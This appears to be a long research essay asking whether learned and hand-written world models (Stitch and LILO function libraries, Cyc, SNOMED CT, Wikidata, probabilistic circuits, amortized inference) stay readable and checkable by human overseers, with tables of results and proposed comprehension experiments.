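Stitch begins with an incomplete pattern such as "3 + something", which matches four places, including the `3 + x` inside the second expression. Filling in the blank never adds matches. The code in the four places has 24 symbols, so no function of this form can save more than 24. If Stitch has already found a function that saves more, it stops considering every function of this form. Here the best function is `fn0(a, b) = 3 + a * b`, which fits three places.

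Stitch is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's compression method and uses about a hundredth of the memory, while compressing programs about as well or better. It can process collections of a few hundred programs, averaging 76 to 189 symbols per program, in seconds or minutes, while DreamCoder's method cannot handle even the simplest of these collections. A machine could therefore soon produce more functions than its developers have time to name.

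### Names from a language model

In LILO, one language model writes programs from task descriptions, and Stitch extracts functions from those programs. A second language model is given each function's code with some examples of its use, and writes a name and a short description. For instance, Stitch extracted an expression that matches a, e, i, o or u and labelled it `fn_42`. The second model renamed it `vowel_regex` and used the new name when describing later functions.

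Grand and colleagues tested whether the names help another language model solve new tasks. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs. "Search" means the system also tries programs systematically, as DreamCoder does.

| System | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model, unnamed functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
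| Language model, named functions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Full LILO (search and named functions) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

Names raised the score by almost 10 points in text editing. The gain of about 2 points on scenes was much smaller than the variation between runs, and drawing did not improve. Without search, the language model, Codex, did best with no library, so even the named functions were harder for it to use than the basic commands. Codex is now several generations old, and newer models may do better. The results are also only indirect evidence about people, who may need names more or less than Codex did.

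### Wrong names for working code

Grand and colleagues report that the language model described several functions poorly. One function draws a polygon with sides two units long. The model called it `double_length_loop_move_rotate` and wrote that the length doubles at every step, so a reader who trusted this description would expect a spiral. Grand and colleagues attribute part of the problem to naming functions in sequence, because the model sometimes repeats a statement that was true of an earlier function.

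Their published listings contain further examples. `filter_objects_by_material` keeps only metal objects, while the similarly named `filter_by_material` lets the user choose the material. According to its description, `append_reverse_cdr` reverses the order of most of a word's pieces, but in the listed tasks it replaces the last letter. Given "cat" and "oj", it should return "caoj", whereas the description implies "acoj".

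Two more functions, `filter_by_color` and `filter_objects_by_color`, have identical descriptions but different code. `filter_by_color` builds a new list of the matching objects. `filter_objects_by_color` overwrites each object of the wrong colour in the original list with a copy of another object. When selecting red objects from a red ball, a blue cube and a red cone, it returns three red objects instead of two. The extra copy doesn't matter if a later step removes duplicates, but it would make a count wrong. If nothing in the list is red, the function returns an object of the wrong colour.

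Wentworth warned about this kind of mismatch when he argued that a node's name is no evidence of what it tracks. The programs still solve their tasks because the descriptions don't affect how the code runs. But a misleading description is worse for a reader than a name like `fn_58`, which would at least have been a reason to look inside the function. Checking a description is simpler for a function than for a neuron, though. A second language model could predict the function's output from the description alone, and a computer could then run the function and compare the results. This would catch the reversed word and the extra red object if somebody chose suitable test cases.

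### Why the shortest library may not be the clearest

Compression favors functions that are long and appear often, whether or not they have a purpose. `fn0` in the Stitch example, which adds three to the product of two numbers, is easy to follow but has no obvious use. LILO's drawing library contains a function that the language model named `pen_forward_rotate_move_pen_forward_rotate`. The name lists the steps, which suggests that the language model found no idea behind them.

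The shortest definitions can also be very abstract. When Ellis and colleagues started DreamCoder with a few basic operations from the 1959 programming language Lisp, it invented `fold` and its opposite, `unfold`, which builds a list instead of reducing one, in about five days on 64 processors. It then defined all its other recursive functions using these two. Functional programmers admire this arrangement, but a beginner would probably find a separate loop for each task easier to read.

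Programmers also move repeated code into short, reusable functions, partly to make it readable. The five-call sorting program is much clearer than the 32-call version. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) studied how people choose what to reuse. They asked 60 people to build a series of black-and-white patterns from simple shapes and let them save any intermediate result as a "helper". All but two people saved at least one, and on average participants needed fewer than half the steps of a solution without helpers.

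When each new pattern extended an earlier one, people's helpers were about as good as those chosen by a DreamCoder-style method. In another experiment, each group of four patterns shared a hidden part. There, people's helpers compressed the whole series better than the algorithm's, which suited only the patterns seen so far. People seem to choose pieces they expect to need later. This partly supports the reply, because people do compress, but it also suggests that an algorithm compressing only past programs will choose different pieces than people do. Neither experiment tested whether people can read a machine's helpers.

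Some newer systems don't rely on compression alone. *ReLay* (2026), which learns functions for laying out analogue circuits, limits each function to eight inputs "for readability". It also requires each function to be used by at least three programs from three independent design groups, which should exclude one designer's odd habits. The system in *Super Library Agent* (2026) writes several applications that share a library. In one comparison, a 750-line library reduced the total code from 8,256 lines to 7,317 and raised accuracy by 3.4 points, but it slightly increased the total description length, so a system that strictly optimised compression should not have used it.

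Language models don't automatically produce good libraries either. When Grand and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of Stitch, it mostly proposed trivial functions that barely shortened the code. *VeriBase* (2026) cites a study of LEGO-Prover, which saves proven lemmas for use in later proofs. The study found that the system rarely reused its lemmas and that they brought no measurable benefit when the amount of computation was held equal. *Chemical classification program synthesis using generative artificial intelligence* reports that more powerful language models typically wrote longer and more complex programs, so better models may not write more readable code.

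Ellis and colleagues and Grand and colleagues measured how well their systems solved tasks, but did not test whether readers understood the learned functions. The libraries were also small. DreamCoder typically trained on 100 to 200 tasks, and LILO allowed at most ten functions per library. A comprehension test could use libraries of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 functions, learned from larger and larger sets of tasks. Programmers who had not seen the system would predict what selected functions return for new inputs and try to find a bug planted in one of them. One group would see the functions without names, another would see them with the language model's names, and a third would see a library that people had written for the same tasks. The inputs should include cases such as [5, 5, 3], where a plausible name leads to the wrong answer.

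The researchers should also record how many other functions each reader opens. If that number and the error rate stayed roughly constant as the library grew, a machine could keep inventing subroutines without making any one of them harder to check. If readers had to open more and more functions, the library would become less readable as it grew, even though every definition could still be traced back to familiar operations.

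## Whether hand-written knowledge stays readable when it grows large

Cyc is a common-sense knowledge base with hand-written rules, and it is far larger than any library that DreamCoder learned. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began it in 1984. According to *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016), the plan was to spend ten years encoding 400 articles from a desk encyclopedia, along with all the background knowledge needed to understand them. Work was still going on nearly four decades later. Cyc uses logic instead of probabilities, so it is not a probabilistic world model. But people named its symbols, so missing labels can't be the reason if it is hard to read.

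### What Cyc contains

Cyc's developers write assertions in a formal language called CycL. In Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), the company behind Cyc gives this version of "dogs have four legs":

```
(relationAllExistsCount Dog anatomicalPart Leg 4)
```

Nearly all assertions in Cyc are true only by default. For example, dogs have four legs by default, but some have three. Cyc can store exceptions for a whole kind or for one individual.

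Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how the developers found knowledge to write down. Someone who reads that a horse went into a barn while "its head" was wet knows that the head is the horse's, because horses have heads and barns don't. A developer would record this fact and then generalize it as far as possible, for example to "animals have heads".

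Each assertion in Cyc holds in a context called a microtheory. A query for Jedi can return several names in the Star Wars microtheory and none in the one for the real world. Assertions within a microtheory must be consistent, but they may contradict assertions in other microtheories. In 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named microtheories, and it could build more by combining them.

A general theorem prover, which searches for any valid chain of deductions, is far too slow for a knowledge base as large as Cyc's. Cyc therefore uses many specialized reasoning modules. One precomputes everything that follows from chains of "is located in", so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Another balances chemical equations. Many modules keep their own copy of the relevant assertions in a format that suits their algorithm.

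In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) counted about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms after 100 person-years of work. By 2021, Cycorp reported 1.5 million concepts, more than 25 million assertions and over 2,000 person-years of work. The number of reasoning modules rose from 20 in 1989 to over 1,100.

Most assessments of Cyc are harsh. Davis writes that AI researchers generally regard it as "a very elaborate failure", although its customers had kept paying for 30 years. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the cost at $200 million and concludes that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. These assessments concern what Cyc achieved, so they don't settle whether it stayed readable.

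### Reading one assertion

Anyone can guess roughly what the line about dogs means, and a programmer could look up `relationAllExistsCount`. The reader also has to check the microtheory. For example, "Fluorine is a gas" is true in a microtheory that assumes ordinary temperatures and pressures, but the assertion itself doesn't include that assumption.

Two developers may use the same symbol in slightly different senses. Davis suspects that this limits Cyc's accuracy, though he presumes that nearly all its assertions are true. For example, one developer might write that a newspaper employs journalists, and another that a newspaper can be folded. Both are right, but the first means a company and the second a printed copy. Together, the two statements imply that some employers can be folded. Someone reading either statement alone would not notice the mistake, because "newspaper" fits both senses.

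Newcomers found Cyc hard to use and its internals even harder to inspect, according to all the reports Davis had heard. He cites a finding that its hierarchy of microtheories was 50 levels deep in places, and asks whether this was deliberate or careless. Reading all 25 million of Cyc's assertions at one minute each would take one person about 208 working years.

### Following one chain of reasoning

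Lenat and Marcus work through a question about a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Cyc can combine the following rules:

- A daughter is one of a person's children.
- People love their children.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- When people find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, they are happy.
- Happy people smile.

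The last two pieces of the chain are the description of the scene and a rule that people who see an event know who did what. Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling, derives a contradiction, and concludes that the person is smiling. Lenat and Marcus say Cyc can produce every step of such an argument and the source of every rule in it. This is an advantage over a neural network, whose written explanation may not match the computation that produced its answer.

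Readers have to take more on trust when chains of reasoning are longer, and Cycorp says its chains often run to hundreds or even thousands of steps. Its software selects a few key steps, translates them into English and lets the reader open any of them for more detail. Cycorp estimates that over 95% of the knowledge behind a typical answer had been in Cyc for years, so the people who built the application may never have seen most of the rules.

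A reader can also agree with every step and still be misled, because each rule has exceptions. If each step in a chain of 100 holds 99% of the time and the exceptions are independent, the whole chain holds only about 37% of the time. Lenat and Marcus accept that long chains of usually-true rules can go wrong. A probabilistic model would calculate how uncertain the conclusion is, if someone had supplied or learned the probabilities.

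### Foreseeing what the whole will conclude

Predicting what Cyc will conclude is harder than tracing a conclusion afterwards. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most residents of the city of Vitoria speak Basque. Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc finds arguments for both languages and selects the one based on the more specific rule, so it answers Basque.

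Someone who had read only the rule about Spaniards would have predicted Spanish. To be sure of the answer, a reader would have to search everything that might bear on Fred to check that no even more specific rule applies. The reader would also need to know how long Cyc will search, because it interrupts modules that exceed their time limits. If Cyc ran out of time before finding the rule about Vitoria, it would presumably answer Spanish.

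A single readable rule can have an enormous number of consequences. Cyc's developers wanted it to infer that no moose is a mouse, and likewise for other such pairs of living things. Writing a separate rule for each pair would have taken around a hundred million rules for the 10,000 most common kinds. They instead wrote one rule: if neither of two biological groups is a subgroup of the other, assume they have no members in common. The rule is short and sensible, but it relies on the hierarchy being complete. If somebody forgot the link from lions to the cat family, the rule would imply that no lion is a cat.

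Lenat and Marcus estimate that Cyc could draw tens of billions of new conclusions in a single step of reasoning. Two years earlier, Cycorp's overview had put the number in the trillions. Reading even ten billion conclusions nonstop, at one per second, would take more than 300 years.

Cyc also does not draw every conclusion that its assertions imply. Around 2013, Lenat's team switched off the general theorem prover, which Cyc used as a last resort, after he noticed that it had timed out on over a million queries in a row. To predict Cyc's answers, a reader would need to know both what the assertions imply and which of those conclusions the specialized modules can reach.

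Size is not the only obstacle. Here is an invented set of three rules for a clinic:

1. A patient whose recorded allergies are all mild is low-risk.
2. Low-risk patients skip the allergy test.
3. A patient who has never taken the test has no recorded allergies.

Together, the three rules imply that patients who have never taken the test will skip it. In logic, "all recorded allergies are mild" is true of anyone with no recorded allergies, so the clinic would treat these patients as low-risk. The rules are a minimal justification for this conclusion, which means that it no longer follows if any one of them is removed. A reader can check the conclusion in a minute once someone points it out. But each rule sounds reasonable, and a reader who saw the three in different files might never put them together.

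### What auditors find in medical terms

SNOMED CT is a clinical terminology that hospitals use to record diseases, procedures and other medical facts. It arranges its concepts in a hierarchy of "is-a" links, so a search for a general condition also finds patients with its subtypes. Outside experts have repeatedly audited SNOMED CT, but not Cyc.

The table combines results from *Taxonomy-Based Approaches to Quality Assurance of Ontologies*, *Outlier concepts auditing methodology for a large family of biomedical ontologies* and *Missing lateral relationships in top-level concepts of an ontology*. Some auditors compared concepts from small groups of similar concepts with concepts from larger groups, because they expected more mistakes in the small groups.

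| Part of SNOMED CT | Concepts the auditors examined | Share with problems |
|---|---|---|
| Specimens, 2004 | From small groups / from other groups | 10.7% / 6.8% |
| Procedures | From small groups / from large groups | 15.4% / 8.8% |
| Specimens, 2018 | 100 chosen at random, out of 1,463 | 14% |
| Eye and vision findings | 96 from a suspect group / 96 others | 44% / 25% |

The last row covers only missing relationships, while the others cover errors more generally. The two results for specimens are not evidence that quality declined, because the auditors selected and judged the concepts differently. Still, experts found problems in 7% to 44% of the concepts they examined, even though every concept in the terminology has a descriptive name.

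Many of the problems are omissions. *Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations* reports that SNOMED CT had no link from accidental nitrous oxide poisoning to accidental poisoning by a gaseous anaesthetic. Both names are clear, and a doctor who saw them side by side would connect them. *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* explains that a missing link can leave relevant patients out of a search, and a wrong link can bring in irrelevant ones. A researcher looking for anaesthetic poisonings could therefore miss the nitrous oxide cases without seeing anything wrong in the results.

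### Errors among Wikidata's classes

Wikidata, a knowledge base that anyone can edit, had more than 120 million entries by 2025, according to *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (2025). Editors classify entries with two relations, *instance of* (Marie Curie is an instance of "human") and *subclass of* ("physicist" is a subclass of "scientist").

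Wikidata contributors often confuse "instance of" with "subclass of". *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) found 44,000 cases in which someone had replaced the first with the second. The new version seems better in the study's examples, so many of these changes were probably corrections. The share of statements that are still wrong could be much higher or lower than this figure suggests, because it only counts edits.

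Some mistakes affect very basic concepts. Wikidata's class of humans should contain only individual people, but *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (2024) found that in June 2024 it did not, partly because Wikidata listed several humans as instances of themselves. The number of classes was also unclear, ranging from 115,000 to 17 million depending on how one counted.

*Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (2024) looked for things in two classes that should share no members. Wikidata classified "linguistic rights activist" as a kind of political activist, which made it a concrete object, and as a kind of social movement, which made it an abstract entity. The second link is wrong, since an activist is not a movement. An editor thinking about language rights could easily have added it, and would see the contradiction only by following both links several levels up the class hierarchy.

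### Whether anyone has to read the whole

Supporters of explicit knowledge can reply that nobody needs to read it all. People rely on game engines that no single person fully understands, and software can find many of the errors in a knowledge base. When a developer adds an assertion to Cyc, a tool flags existing knowledge that seems to contradict it. The developer can then correct the mistake or put the conflicting assertions in separate microtheories.

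The audits are good evidence for this reply. The scientific director of SNOMED CT confirmed all the errors that one audit of specimens found, and later releases corrected them. Wikidata had a wrong statement about what kind of thing a gene is. It caused contradictions in many of the classes below gene, and fixing that one statement removed most of them. This resembles Pearl's local repair of the pavement network, except that here the effects spread widely, and the effects of a bad edit in the same place would spread just as far.

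Software can also suggest missing links. One program proposed 982 new links for SNOMED CT, and an expert accepted 118 of a sample of 150. The sample came from two parts of the terminology that had 824 of the proposals, so about 650 of those are probably correct. But about one in five was wrong, so someone who knows what the terms mean still has to check them.

Checks for contradictions don't catch every error. The missing link for nitrous oxide contradicts nothing, and neither do the clinic's three rules. To find such errors, someone has to ask the system questions and notice a bad answer. Cycorp provides tools for regression tests, which rerun old questions after a change to see whether any answers have become worse. Davis wanted the Cyc team to publish its methods and results for such tests. Like the recorded games used to test the code world models, regression tests cover only situations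 that somebody has thought to include.

Good maintenance also takes coordination. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total, partly because their work was less coherent. Tools and local repair can evidently keep a large knowledge base useful, but they help an overseer less if a single bad conclusion could do serious harm before anyone can correct it.

### From hand-written to learned knowledge

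The error rates in SNOMED CT and Wikidata measure human mistakes, and a machine would make different ones. It might apply "instance of" more consistently than thousands of volunteers but invent classes that nobody recognizes. The difficulty of foreseeing what the rules will do is more likely to carry over to learned models, because it comes from how rules and exceptions combine. A learned model with as many interacting rules as Cyc would have the same problem even if somebody named all its parts correctly.

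Assuming a 2,000-hour working year, Cyc's developers spent an average of about ten minutes per assertion, including time spent on the software. At that rate, a billion assertions would take about 80,000 person-years, so machines would have to write most of a model that size.

Lenat and Marcus describe an early attempt to have GPT-3 translate a question into CycL. The question was whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result impressed the Cyc team at first, but on closer reading they found that it made the date the thing touching the object and gave several relations the wrong names. Newer language models would probably do better, but the example shows that machine-written knowledge can be full of familiar words and still briefly fool the people best qualified to read it.

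Davis compares Cyc with NELL, a system that learned its facts from the web. Outsiders can easily estimate how many of NELL's confident beliefs are false by downloading a few hundred and checking them. It is much harder to measure what a knowledge base lacks, because nobody has a complete list of common sense to compare it with. Similarly, checking a sample of rules from a learned world model could reveal that some are wrong, but not that the model lacks an exception on which a safe decision depends.

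## Whether exact answers make a model understandable

An overseer who can't read all of Cyc can still query it, but its search may run out of time before finding the relevant rule. Large Bayesian networks have a similar problem, since exact updating can take too long and approximate answers may be wrong. Probabilistic circuits, which represent a distribution as a network of weighted sums and products, avoid this problem by answering many probability questions exactly and quickly. People who can get exact answers from a model may not need to read it.

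### Rain and sprinkler as a circuit

A circuit has three types of node. A leaf outputs the probability of one variable's value. A product node multiplies the outputs of its children, the nodes that feed into it. A sum node outputs a weighted average of its children's outputs, with weights that add up to 1.

The earlier numbers for rain and the sprinkler fit into a circuit with one sum node, two product nodes and four leaves:

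```
sum
  0.5 × product A:  rain leaf (0.2) × sprinkler leaf (0.5)
  0.5 × product B:  rain leaf (0.6) × sprinkler leaf (0.1)
```

The numbers in brackets are the leaves' outputs for rain and for a running sprinkler. In dry weather, the rain leaf in product A outputs 0.8 instead. The probability of rain with the sprinkler on is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.08

To get the probability of rain whatever the sprinkler is doing, we set both sprinkler leaves to 1 and run the same calculation:

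0.5 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.4

This works because each sprinkler leaf's probabilities for "on" and "off" add up to 1. Dividing the two results gives a 20% chance that the sprinkler is on when it rains. With 100 unknown yes-or-no variables, a full table would require adding about 10³⁰ entries, but the circuit would still need only one pass. Leland and Choi (2025) point out in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* that a suitable circuit can answer such a question in time proportional to its size.

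### The conditions for exact answers

Setting leaves to 1 gives the right answer if the circuit meets two conditions. One is smoothness, which means that all the children of a sum node cover the same variables. If product B had no sprinkler leaf, the circuit's outputs for the four combinations of rain and sprinkler would add up to 1.5, so they wouldn't be probabilities.

Decomposability means that the children of a product node share no variables. Suppose a product node multiplied two leaves that gave rain probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. Setting both leaves to 1 would give 1, but the node's outputs for rain and no rain sum to 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44. According to *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (2017), designers can make any circuit smooth with modest overhead, but decomposability is harder to enforce.

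*Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (2024) explains that the two conditions aren't enough to find the most probable combination of values. In the example, both products contribute to the probability of every combination. Adding their contributions gives 0.38 for no rain with the sprinkler off, the most probable combination, and 0.32 for rain with the sprinkler off. Replacing every sum with its largest term would wrongly pick rain with the sprinkler off, because the largest term is product B's contribution to that combination, 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27.

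The shortcut is exact if the circuit is also deterministic, which means that for any complete set of values, at most one child of each sum node has a non-zero output. We can make the circuit deterministic by giving each product an extra leaf that records the season. The shortcut then correctly returns "autumn or winter, rain, sprinkler off" as the most probable complete state. However, the most probable weather was dry when we left out the season. Both answers are exact, but an overseer who didn't know which variables the question included could draw the wrong conclusion from either.

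### What exact answers offer an overseer

Probabilistic reasoning needs only two rules, one for adding up over unknowns and one for taking observations into account. In *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, Peharz (2026) says that applying these rules is in general a "computational nightmare" and presents circuits as a hybrid of graphical models and neural networks that avoids it. A circuit that covers all the variables can predict both a disease and which unrecorded symptoms are likely, whereas a neural network trained to predict the disease from symptoms can predict only the disease. Circuits can also compute averages, such as the expected cost of a treatment.

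The same calculations also give some attribution scores, which measure how much each observation influenced a conclusion. In the pavement example, the chance of rain was 31% when the pavement was wet and the sprinkler was on. Without the sprinkler observation it was 68%, and the difference measures the sprinkler's influence. This takes one extra calculation per observation. Shapley values, a popular alternative, average an observation's effect over subsets of the others. Thirty observations have more than a billion subsets, so computing exact Shapley values requires a further shortcut.

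Exactness matters most for rare events. In 10,000 simulated runs, an event with a probability of one in a million has a 99% chance of never occurring, but a circuit can compute its probability as easily as any other. That probability is exact only for the model, however, and may be badly wrong if the training data contained almost no such events.

### Sum nodes have no names

The sum node in the example represents the season, but nothing in the circuit labels it that way. A reader might guess this from the leaves, because product A combines little rain with frequent watering. Every sum node acts as a latent variable that selects one of its children, and training leaves it unnamed, like the topics in a topic model.

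Large circuits have many of these choices. *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck, 2024) introduced PyJuice, software that trains circuits 10 to 100 times faster than earlier systems. The largest circuit tested had about 2 million nodes and 2.03 billion edges, and fitted on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. As with topics, only the hidden states need names, but there can be many of those too. *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (Shao and Liu, 2026) studied a circuit for small image patches with 563 hidden variables and up to 2,048 states for each. At that maximum, the circuit would have over 1.1 million states, and naming them at a minute each would take one person almost ten years of full-time work.

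Exact answers make this work easier, because one pass up the circuit and one back down give the probability of every hidden state for a given image. A reader, or a language model, could then collect the images in which each state is probable and look for what they share.

The states may change during training, however. Shao and Liu followed one hidden variable with 256 states and recorded which state was most probable for each image. Only 23% of images had the same most probable state after 400 updates as after 50, and 48% had the same one after 800 as after 400. The result was more stable for images where one state was much more probable than the others. Anyone who named the states early would have had to check the names again later. Shao and Liu also prove that standard training methods can't make the states different if they all start out identical. A state's role therefore depends partly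 on arbitrary differences at the start, and names from one training run may not fit the next.

### Borrowing hidden states from a neural network

A more basic problem with early large circuits was that adding parameters soon stopped improving them. Liu, Zhang and Van den Broeck (2022), in *Scaling Up Probabilistic Circuits by Latent Variable Distillation*, blamed the training method and used a neural network to guide it. One of their circuits was a hidden Markov model of 32-token sequences from Wikipedia, where a token is a word or part of one. To choose a hidden state for position 30, they used the language model BERT to convert the last three tokens of each sequence into a list of numbers. They grouped these lists into clusters and used each sequence's cluster number as its hidden state. After doing this for every position, they fitted the circuit to the text and the assigned states together,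 then trained it further on the text alone. Circuits trained this way kept improving as parameters were added.

This gives the hidden states some meaning at the start, since similar endings share a state. But the states still have numbers instead of names, their meaning comes from a network that people can't read, and later training may change that meaning. In Shao and Liu's experiments, a simple random start also fitted images better than distillation at five of seven circuit sizes, so a circuit can evidently fit its data well without starting from states that get their meaning from a neural network.

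*Understanding the Distillation Process from Deep Generative Models to Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2023) reports that a circuit trained this way can even outperform its neural teacher. Researchers also use circuits to steer language models, for instance to make them write a sentence that contains certain words. The usual approach combines two probabilities:

P(next word | text, constraint) ∝ P(next word | text) × P(constraint | text, next word)

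The language model supplies the first factor and a circuit supplies the second. Suppose the sentence must contain "frisbee", and the language model gives "the" a probability of 60% and "a" 40%. If the circuit estimates that "frisbee" will follow in 10% of continuations after "the" and 30% after "a", the products are 6% and 12%, so "a" becomes twice as likely as "the". The circuit's calculation is exact, but it describes the circuit's own distribution, which only roughly imitates the language model's. An overseer who used a circuit to answer questions about a language model would likewise get exact answers about a rough imitation of it.

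### How the best circuits compare with neural networks

In *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) made much larger circuits practical by replacing each full table of weights between hidden states with a product of two sparse ones. For 262,144 hidden states, this reduces the computation per token by a factor of 256. Their largest text model had 524,288 hidden states.

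The table compares the circuits with neural models on the same data. Lower scores are better. Scores in bits show how many bits a model needs to encode each character or colour value. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

| Data | Measure | Best circuit | Weaker neural model | Stronger neural model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | Bits per colour value | 4.62 | 4.09 (Glow) | 3.72 (VDM) |
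| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | Bits per colour value | 4.33 | 3.81 (Glow) | 3.40 (VDM) |
| text8, single characters | Bits per character | 1.57 | at most 1.61 (D3PM) | at most 1.47 (SEDD) |
| One Billion Word | Perplexity | 190 | at most 138 (D3PM) | at most 40 (SEDD) |

The circuit comes close to the neural models on single characters and generates text about 200 times faster than D3PM. It is far behind on whole words and images, even though the neural models date from 2018 to 2024 and are not today's best. A 32 × 32 image has 3,072 colour values, so a gap of 0.9 bits per value adds up to more than 2,700 bits per image. Some papers report circuit scores close to 4.0 on the smaller images, but they simplify the colours first, which makes the task easier.

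Shao and Liu's measurements suggest that circuits leave most of their capacity unused. Shao and Liu split each image patch into two parts and measured, in bits, how much one part reveals about the other. With 2,048 states, a hidden variable can convey up to 11 bits between the parts. The trained circuit conveyed 3.62 bits on average, while the parts of real images shared at least 8.37. Each doubling of the number of states raised the limit by 1 bit but raised the amount the trained circuit conveyed by only 0.23.

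Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, give two reasons why circuits trail Transformers on language. One is that a circuit predicts the next token by taking a weighted average of fixed distributions, one per hidden state. If every state gives "Paris" at most 70%, the average can't reach 90%. A Transformer adds up scores before turning them into probabilities, which makes sharp predictions easier. When Zhao and colleagues gave a hidden Markov model this kind of output, it matched a two-layer Transformer on a small collection of text. But the modified model no longer consists only of weighted sums and products, so setting leaves to 1 no longer gives exact answers.

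The other reason is that most circuits fix in advance which variables interact through which nodes. Zhao and colleagues tested this on artificial sequences that repeated either nearby or distant tokens.

| Error on new sequences | Circuit arranged for nearby tokens | Circuit arranged for distant tokens | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats nearby tokens | 3.16 | 6.28 | 3.02 |
| Repeats distant tokens | 6.30 | 3.14 | 3.02 |

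A circuit nearly matches the Transformer when its arrangement suits the pattern in the data, but real sentences contain both patterns. Combining circuits with different arrangements helped on artificial data that mixed the two patterns, but not on newspaper text. A circuit's fixed arrangement does help readers, who have to learn it only once, whereas a Transformer's connections change with every input. Making circuits more flexible could therefore make them harder to follow.

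### Attempts to explain learned circuits

*Explaining Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2021) is an attempt to explain the hidden nodes in sum-product networks, a type of circuit. It covers networks learned by the LearnSPN algorithm, which adds a product node when it can divide the variables into independent groups and a sum node when it divides the records into subsets. Readers can try to name a sum node's branches by what the records in each subset have in common. A node deep in the circuit is harder to describe because its records have already passed through many divisions.

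*Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) gives a circuit named attributes to reason about, and a trained model recognizes those attributes in the input. People can follow the circuit's reasoning, but they have to trust the trained model to recognize the attributes correctly.

Zhang and colleagues, like Shao and Liu, judge circuits by how well they fit data and how much computation they need, so their work on scaling doesn't show whether people understand the results. Topic models that predicted text better tended to make less sense to people, so circuits that fit data better could even have less meaningful hidden states.

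### Asking instead of reading

To question a model, an overseer needs a variable that stands for what they want to know, so even a model that gives exact answers needs interpretability work to identify what its variables represent. A circuit trained on street images can give the exact probability that one pixel is red given the pixels around it, but it has no leaf for "pedestrian". Even if one of its hidden states tracks pedestrians, somebody would have to find and check that state before asking how likely a pedestrian is. The same is true of "cure Alzheimer's" in an AGI's world model.

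The overseer also has to think of the right question. In a model with 20 yes-or-no variables, each variable can be observed as yes, observed as no, or left unknown, which gives about 3.5 billion possible sets of observations, too many for anyone to try. In the invented clinic, where three sensible rules caused untested patients to skip the allergy test, a single question about untested patients would have revealed the fault, but nobody had a reason to ask it.

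Supporters of querying have a good reply, which is that the overseer can work backwards by naming a bad outcome and asking for the most probable situation that leads to it. For the clinic, the outcome might be "a patient with a serious allergy skips the test", and the answer could include that the patient had never taken such a test. The overseer could then rule out that situation and ask for the next most probable one. This finds causes that nobody suspected, but somebody still has to name the outcome, and the answer is exact only if the circuit is deterministic. A dangerous situation may also come far down the list if it is rare.

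Exact answers to these questions don't show what an action would cause, either. Circuits built from the three equivalent graphs of rain, wetness and slipperiness would give identical answers to every question about observations, even though the graphs predict different effects of wetting the ground with a hose.

Researchers could test how far asking a circuit questions can replace reading its structure by planting faults in one that models something they understand, such as a simulated clinic. Four groups would then look for the faults. The first could ask the circuit any question, the second would see its structure with descriptions of the hidden states, and the third could do both. The fourth would question a neural model that has the same faults and computes its answers by simulation. Some faults should involve named variables and others only hidden states, and the researchers should repeat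 the test with larger and larger circuits. If people who could only question the circuit found as many faults at every size as those who could also see its structure, overseers could do without reading it. If they found no more than the people questioning the neural model, exact answers would have added little.

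## Whether fast neural inference hides the reasoning

Probabilistic circuits give exact answers because their structure meets strict conditions, and most richer world models don't meet them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that in such models, reasoning is hard only from effects back to causes. Computing how likely rain is to wet the grass is easy. But computing how likely it is that rain explains wet grass requires summing over every other kind of weather and everything nobody mentioned, such as whether someone turned on the sprinklers. Methods that sample one explanation after another avoid the full sum, but they can be slow and may never reach an explanation very different from those they have already tried.

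Amortized inference uses a neural network, often called a recognition network, to infer a model's latent variables. Nobody can read the network's weights, but whether this hides the system's reasoning depends on the network's role. If the network only speeds up inference in a model that is complete without it, people can check its answers against the model. But if it is part of the model, the meaning of the latent variables depends on its weights.

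### From the Helmholtz machine to inference compilation

In 1995 Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described the Helmholtz machine, which trains a generative model and a recognition network in alternating phases. In the "wake" phase, the recognition network infers causes for real data, and the generative model learns to produce such data from those causes. In the "sleep" phase, the generative model generates causes and matching data, and the recognition network learns to recover the causes from the data.

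Variational autoencoders later trained both parts together on a single objective. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, start from this equation:

log P(x) = L + KL(q(z | x) ‖ P(z | x))

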